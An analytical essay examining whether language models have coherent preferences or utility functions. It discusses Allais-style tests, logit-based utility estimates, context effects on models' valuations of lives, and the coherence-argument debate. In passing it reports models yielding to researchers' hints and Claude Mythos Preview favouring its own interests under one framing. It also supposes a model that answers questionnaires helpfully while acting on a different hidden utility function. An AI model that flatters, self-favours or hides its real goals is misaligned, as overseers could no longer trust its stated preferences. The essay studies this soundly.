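When a rule people accept conflicts with a choice they have made, what they do next is better evidence of whether they endorse the rule. Researchers could run Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment on a language model, including the absurd opposites of the axioms. They would need to use unfamiliar lotteries, because the model might otherwise recognise Allais's example and give the answer associated with it.

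A test of chatbots would need one more control, because they tend to act on hints about what a researcher wants. The researchers could sometimes tell the model that two consistent choices conflict. If it revised these as readily as choices that really do conflict, its revisions would show only that it goes along with criticism.

Even if the model passed, its revisions would end with the conversation. Savage kept his new view of the Allais choices, but a model starts each conversation with the same dispositions as before, so most users would get the answer it gives before reflecting.

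A developer could make the change permanent through training. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a way to train a model to follow the axioms using only its own answers, without anyone choosing a utility function for it. The model's compliance would then be evidence that the training had worked, but not that the model had thought about the axioms and accepted them.

### Is there a settled preference underneath?

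*Levels of Analysis* gives a reason to treat some violations as errors. A model that fails one test of rationality may still be able to choose rationally, because the question's wording and the testing method also affect its answers.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found violations that fit this description. They had twelve models choose between investments described only by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive, and the models rejected investments that were clearly worse than another on offer. But adding such an investment as a third option could change how strongly a model favoured one of the other two.

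To measure this, the researchers used the scores, called logits, that a language model gives to each possible next piece of text. The scores for the two letters determine the odds of each answer:

P(A)/P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B)/τ)

where u_A and u_B are the scores and τ is the temperature. Suppose a model answers "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, so the scores differ by 0.41. If a third option then takes 10% of the answers, and the gap between the first two scores stays the same, A and B should get 54% and 36%. If they get 45% each, the gap has disappeared, even though neither investment has changed.

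Buchanan and Foster treat the scores as utilities because the formula is identical to one economists use for human choices. But the formula applies to every question a model answers. When someone asks for the capital of France, "Paris" gets the highest score, and nobody concludes that the model likes Paris. The researchers therefore don't rely on the formula alone, and test whether the scores behave like preferences when the set of options changes.

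They conclude that a model's ranking of investments is fairly stable, but that the strength of its preferences varies enough to change its choices only when two options are nearly equal. This result fits the economists' defence because almost anyone would consider a useless third option irrelevant, so an economist can call its effect an error without knowing the model's preferences.

The effects of deployment contexts are harder to dismiss as errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 weighed an AI's self-modification against human deaths differently in a school essay than in a news article, and an outsider can't point to an error in either weighting. Averaging doesn't remove these effects, because many of them shift the results in a consistent direction.

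Someone would have to decide which context's answers count as the model's preferences. When a patient's answers conflict, her doctor can ask her which one she stands by, and her reply has authority because the life in question is hers. A model can also be asked which answer it stands by, but it will reply in some context, and someone would still have to decide whether that context counts. A developer has the authority to decide how its model should behave, and could declare that only the answers to a plain question count, but this wouldn't show what the model prefers.

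Bernheim and Rangel's method avoids this decision by keeping only the rankings that hold in every context. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking of human-life outcomes would remain, but exchange rates would become ranges. Suppose a model values one Japanese life as much as four American lives in one context and ten in another. The method would rank saving one Japanese person above saving three Americans and below saving eleven, but it would not rank it against saving five or eight.

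### Does removing inconsistency recover the preference?

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested whether language models satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, satisfied these conditions best, and steering them towards an emotion made them only slightly less consistent with the conditions. *Revealed Rationality* cites evidence that violations are smaller in later generations of models.

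Reasoning may not be the procedure that the defence needs, because more consistent answers aren't necessarily closer to a preference the model already had. Haiku accepted a much higher tax when it could reason first, and the axioms give no basis for choosing between the two figures. Reasoning seemed to help GPT-5.4 identify which life most Americans would prefer, but it made some of the model's estimates of their trade-offs less accurate.

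Training has the same limitation because, as with people, there are three ways to repair a cycle of three choices, and each puts a different outcome at the top of the ranking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a related worry, that an agent could stop pursuing its original goals, even approximately, in order to obey the axioms.

Economists can at least use estimates of how people typically distort probabilities and losses to correct patients' answers. These estimates don't apply to language models. All nine chatbots that Marks and Vollberg tested gave losses less weight than the correction for the patient with back pain assumes, so applying the human figure to them would add a distortion instead of removing one.

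### A defence against a different objection

Economists needed a defence because people have preferences but their choices violate the axioms. By contrast, GPT-4o's choices rarely formed a cycle, and the models in Buchanan and Foster's study also did well on transitivity. But it is uncertain whether the utilities fitted to these choices measure anything the models prefer. The economists' defence assumes that they do, because it treats violations as errors in expressing a preference that already exists.

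A norm about how to choose isn't evidence of what someone prefers. Spending no more than you earn may be good advice, but nobody could work out what you buy from the fact that you follow it. Similarly, we can agree that GPT-4o's preferences ought to be transitive, and find that its choices are transitive, like the letter-counting program's, without learning whether it values Japanese lives more than American ones.

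### Will capable models become coherent anyway?

Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more ambitious argument for utility functions, about how AI systems will choose rather than how they should. They argued that incoherent choices waste resources, so capable agents will tend to stop making them. For example, an agent with circular preferences may pay for a series of trades that returns it to where it started, wasting resources it could have used for something it wants. Yudkowsky sets out his version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an article on the website Arbital.

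*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways the pressure towards coherence could work. An agent might notice that its incoherence is wasteful and reform itself, its developers might remove the waste, or it might lose out to more coherent competitors. If the pressure is strong, a utility function could accurately describe future models even if it describes today's poorly. Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models are more coherent could then be an early sign of this change.

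In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) replies that any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to everything else. Even a robot that only twitches maximises a function of this kind. Shah adds that such a robot doesn't seem to have preferences, and that no coherence argument shows that an agent must have any.

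Grace answers that behaviour can look coherent from outside and still conflict with what an agent wants. In her example, an AI assistant agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. Someone could invent a utility function that rewards this sequence, but if the assistant would rather not waste money, it has a reason to change.

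Grace claims only that this pressure makes goal-directed behaviour more likely. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people still make the Allais choices. She also accepts that the argument may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences, so it doesn't settle whether language models have any. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices using an internal direction, which may be something the pressure could act on, but the evidence for that direction comes from their experiments, not from the coherence argument.

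In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) raises the different problem that the axioms apply to preferences between hypothetical options at a single moment, but the prediction is about what agents do over time. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. She has wasted $150 if outcomes are places, because she ends up where she began, but she may have thought the trip was worth the money if outcomes are whole journeys.

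Restricting outcomes to momentary states of the world would make the traveller incoherent, but it would also exclude reasonable goals, such as writing a book that somebody reads every year for a thousand years. Even with that restriction, she never returns to exactly the same state, because she remembers the journey. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident that his two definitions of coherence over time were useful, but he stood by the broad argument.

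This problem is less serious for questionnaires, because researchers can return a model to the same state by starting a new conversation. It is more serious when someone uses the elicited utilities to predict how the model will carry out a long task, because everything the model has already done in the task can affect its next choice.

The coherence argument also relies on a mathematical result that may not exist, namely that an agent risks making itself worse off by its own standards unless it maximises expected utility. Its supporters often cite "coherence theorems" for this, but *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) examines the theorems they cite and finds none that establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem establishes which preferences expected utility can represent, not whether other preferences lead to losses. The complete class theorem does concern bad strategies,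 but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Oslo and a job in Lisbon. If it is indifferent, an extra $100 a year should make it choose Oslo. If it still has no preference with the extra money, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Such an agent might trade the Oslo job with the extra $100 for the Lisbon job, then trade that for the Oslo job without the extra $100, which would leave it worse off.

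An agent with preferential gaps can avoid being exploited, even without a utility function, by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent plans ahead, knows which trades are coming, and has no intransitive strict preferences.

A critic gave a short proof in the comments that an agent can't have circular preferences if nobody can exploit it. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but pointed out that an agent can avoid cycles without maximising expected utility. The critic's proof also assumes that the agent can put a price on every exchange, which requires complete preferences.

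Forced choice makes preferential gaps easy to miss. Buchanan and Foster measure completeness by the probability that a model replies with one of the offered letters, so a model that can't rank the options still gets the highest score if it always picks a letter. When GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option was labelled A, which could reflect a preferential gap rather than indifference.

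Coherence is also not always worth having. *Beyond Preferences* cites Bales's argument that maximising expected utility brings limited benefits and can have considerable drawbacks. An agent gains nothing from being immune to trades that nobody will offer it, and keeping all its choices consistent takes computing power it could use for other things. Many companies survive even though their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular choices.

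Supporters can make the weaker claim that agents will become coherent where incoherence worsens their results. If developers reward a model for results, such as working code or money earned, strategies that keep undoing their own progress will score badly. *Absolutist AI* (2023) points out that this depends on the training, because developers can also reward a system for things other than outcomes.

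If this narrower claim is right, we should expect models to become coherent about money long before they become coherent about lives. A model that values one Japanese life at two American lives in one conversation and at ten in the next loses nothing, because nobody makes such trades with it. So this version of the argument, though the easiest to defend, gives the least support to the exchange rates between lives, which have attracted the most attention. Even a fully coherent agent might also answer a questionnaire as the helpful assistant its developers want, but act on a different utility function.

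### What each use requires

Researchers may want to use a model's utilities to predict its behaviour, judge its welfare, or specify what it should value. These uses require different kinds of validity.

Utilities used only for prediction need only predictive validity. As with Friedman's billiard player, it doesn't matter whether the model uses a utility function, or whose preferences the utilities describe. A bank that wants to predict how a model will invest should test it on the kinds of investments and instructions it will be given. Correcting the model's utilities to fit the axioms could make the predictions worse, because the corrected utilities leave out errors that the model will still make.

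Using the utilities to judge a model's welfare is much more demanding. They must measure a preference that exists and causes the answers, as Borsboom requires. They also need discriminant validity, to separate the model's own preferences from those of a character it is playing and from its estimates of what people want. Convergent validity would help show that the preference isn't a product of one type of question. Even then, someone would have to argue that satisfying the preference is good for the model.

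Obeying the axioms is neither sufficient nor necessary for having welfare. The letter-counting program obeys transitivity but has no welfare, while people who make the Allais choices violate the axioms and do have welfare. Claude Mythos Preview put its own interests first more often when the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team. A norm of consistency gives Anthropic a reason to want the same answer whoever asks, but no reason to think the answers under one framing are closer to the model's real preference than the answers under another.

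The normative defence helps when someone wants to specify what a model should value. If software acting for a customer will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start, the customer loses money. Developers therefore have a reason to want transitive choices, whatever the model would have preferred without their training.

Buchanan and Foster show how a developer might do this. They trained an open-source model towards several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. One of their sample questions offers portfolio A, with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B, with 12% and 20%. A common formula values a portfolio at its expected return minus half the client's risk aversion, r, times the variance. That gives

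A = 0.05 − 0.005r

B = 0.12 − 0.02r

A and B are equally good when r is about 4.7. A model should choose B for a client whose r is 3 and A for a client whose r is 6. The model's original attitude to risk doesn't affect which choice is right.

The client's r still has to be a valid measure of what the client wants, so the conflicts between methods of measuring human preferences matter here too. The developer also needs evidence of predictive validity, meaning that the model follows its specified utilities outside the training questions. *Revealed Rationality* notes that a model can satisfy the axioms while pursuing the wrong objectives. A developer might not want completeness in every domain, since a model that declines to rank lives by nationality may be better than one that ranks them consistently.
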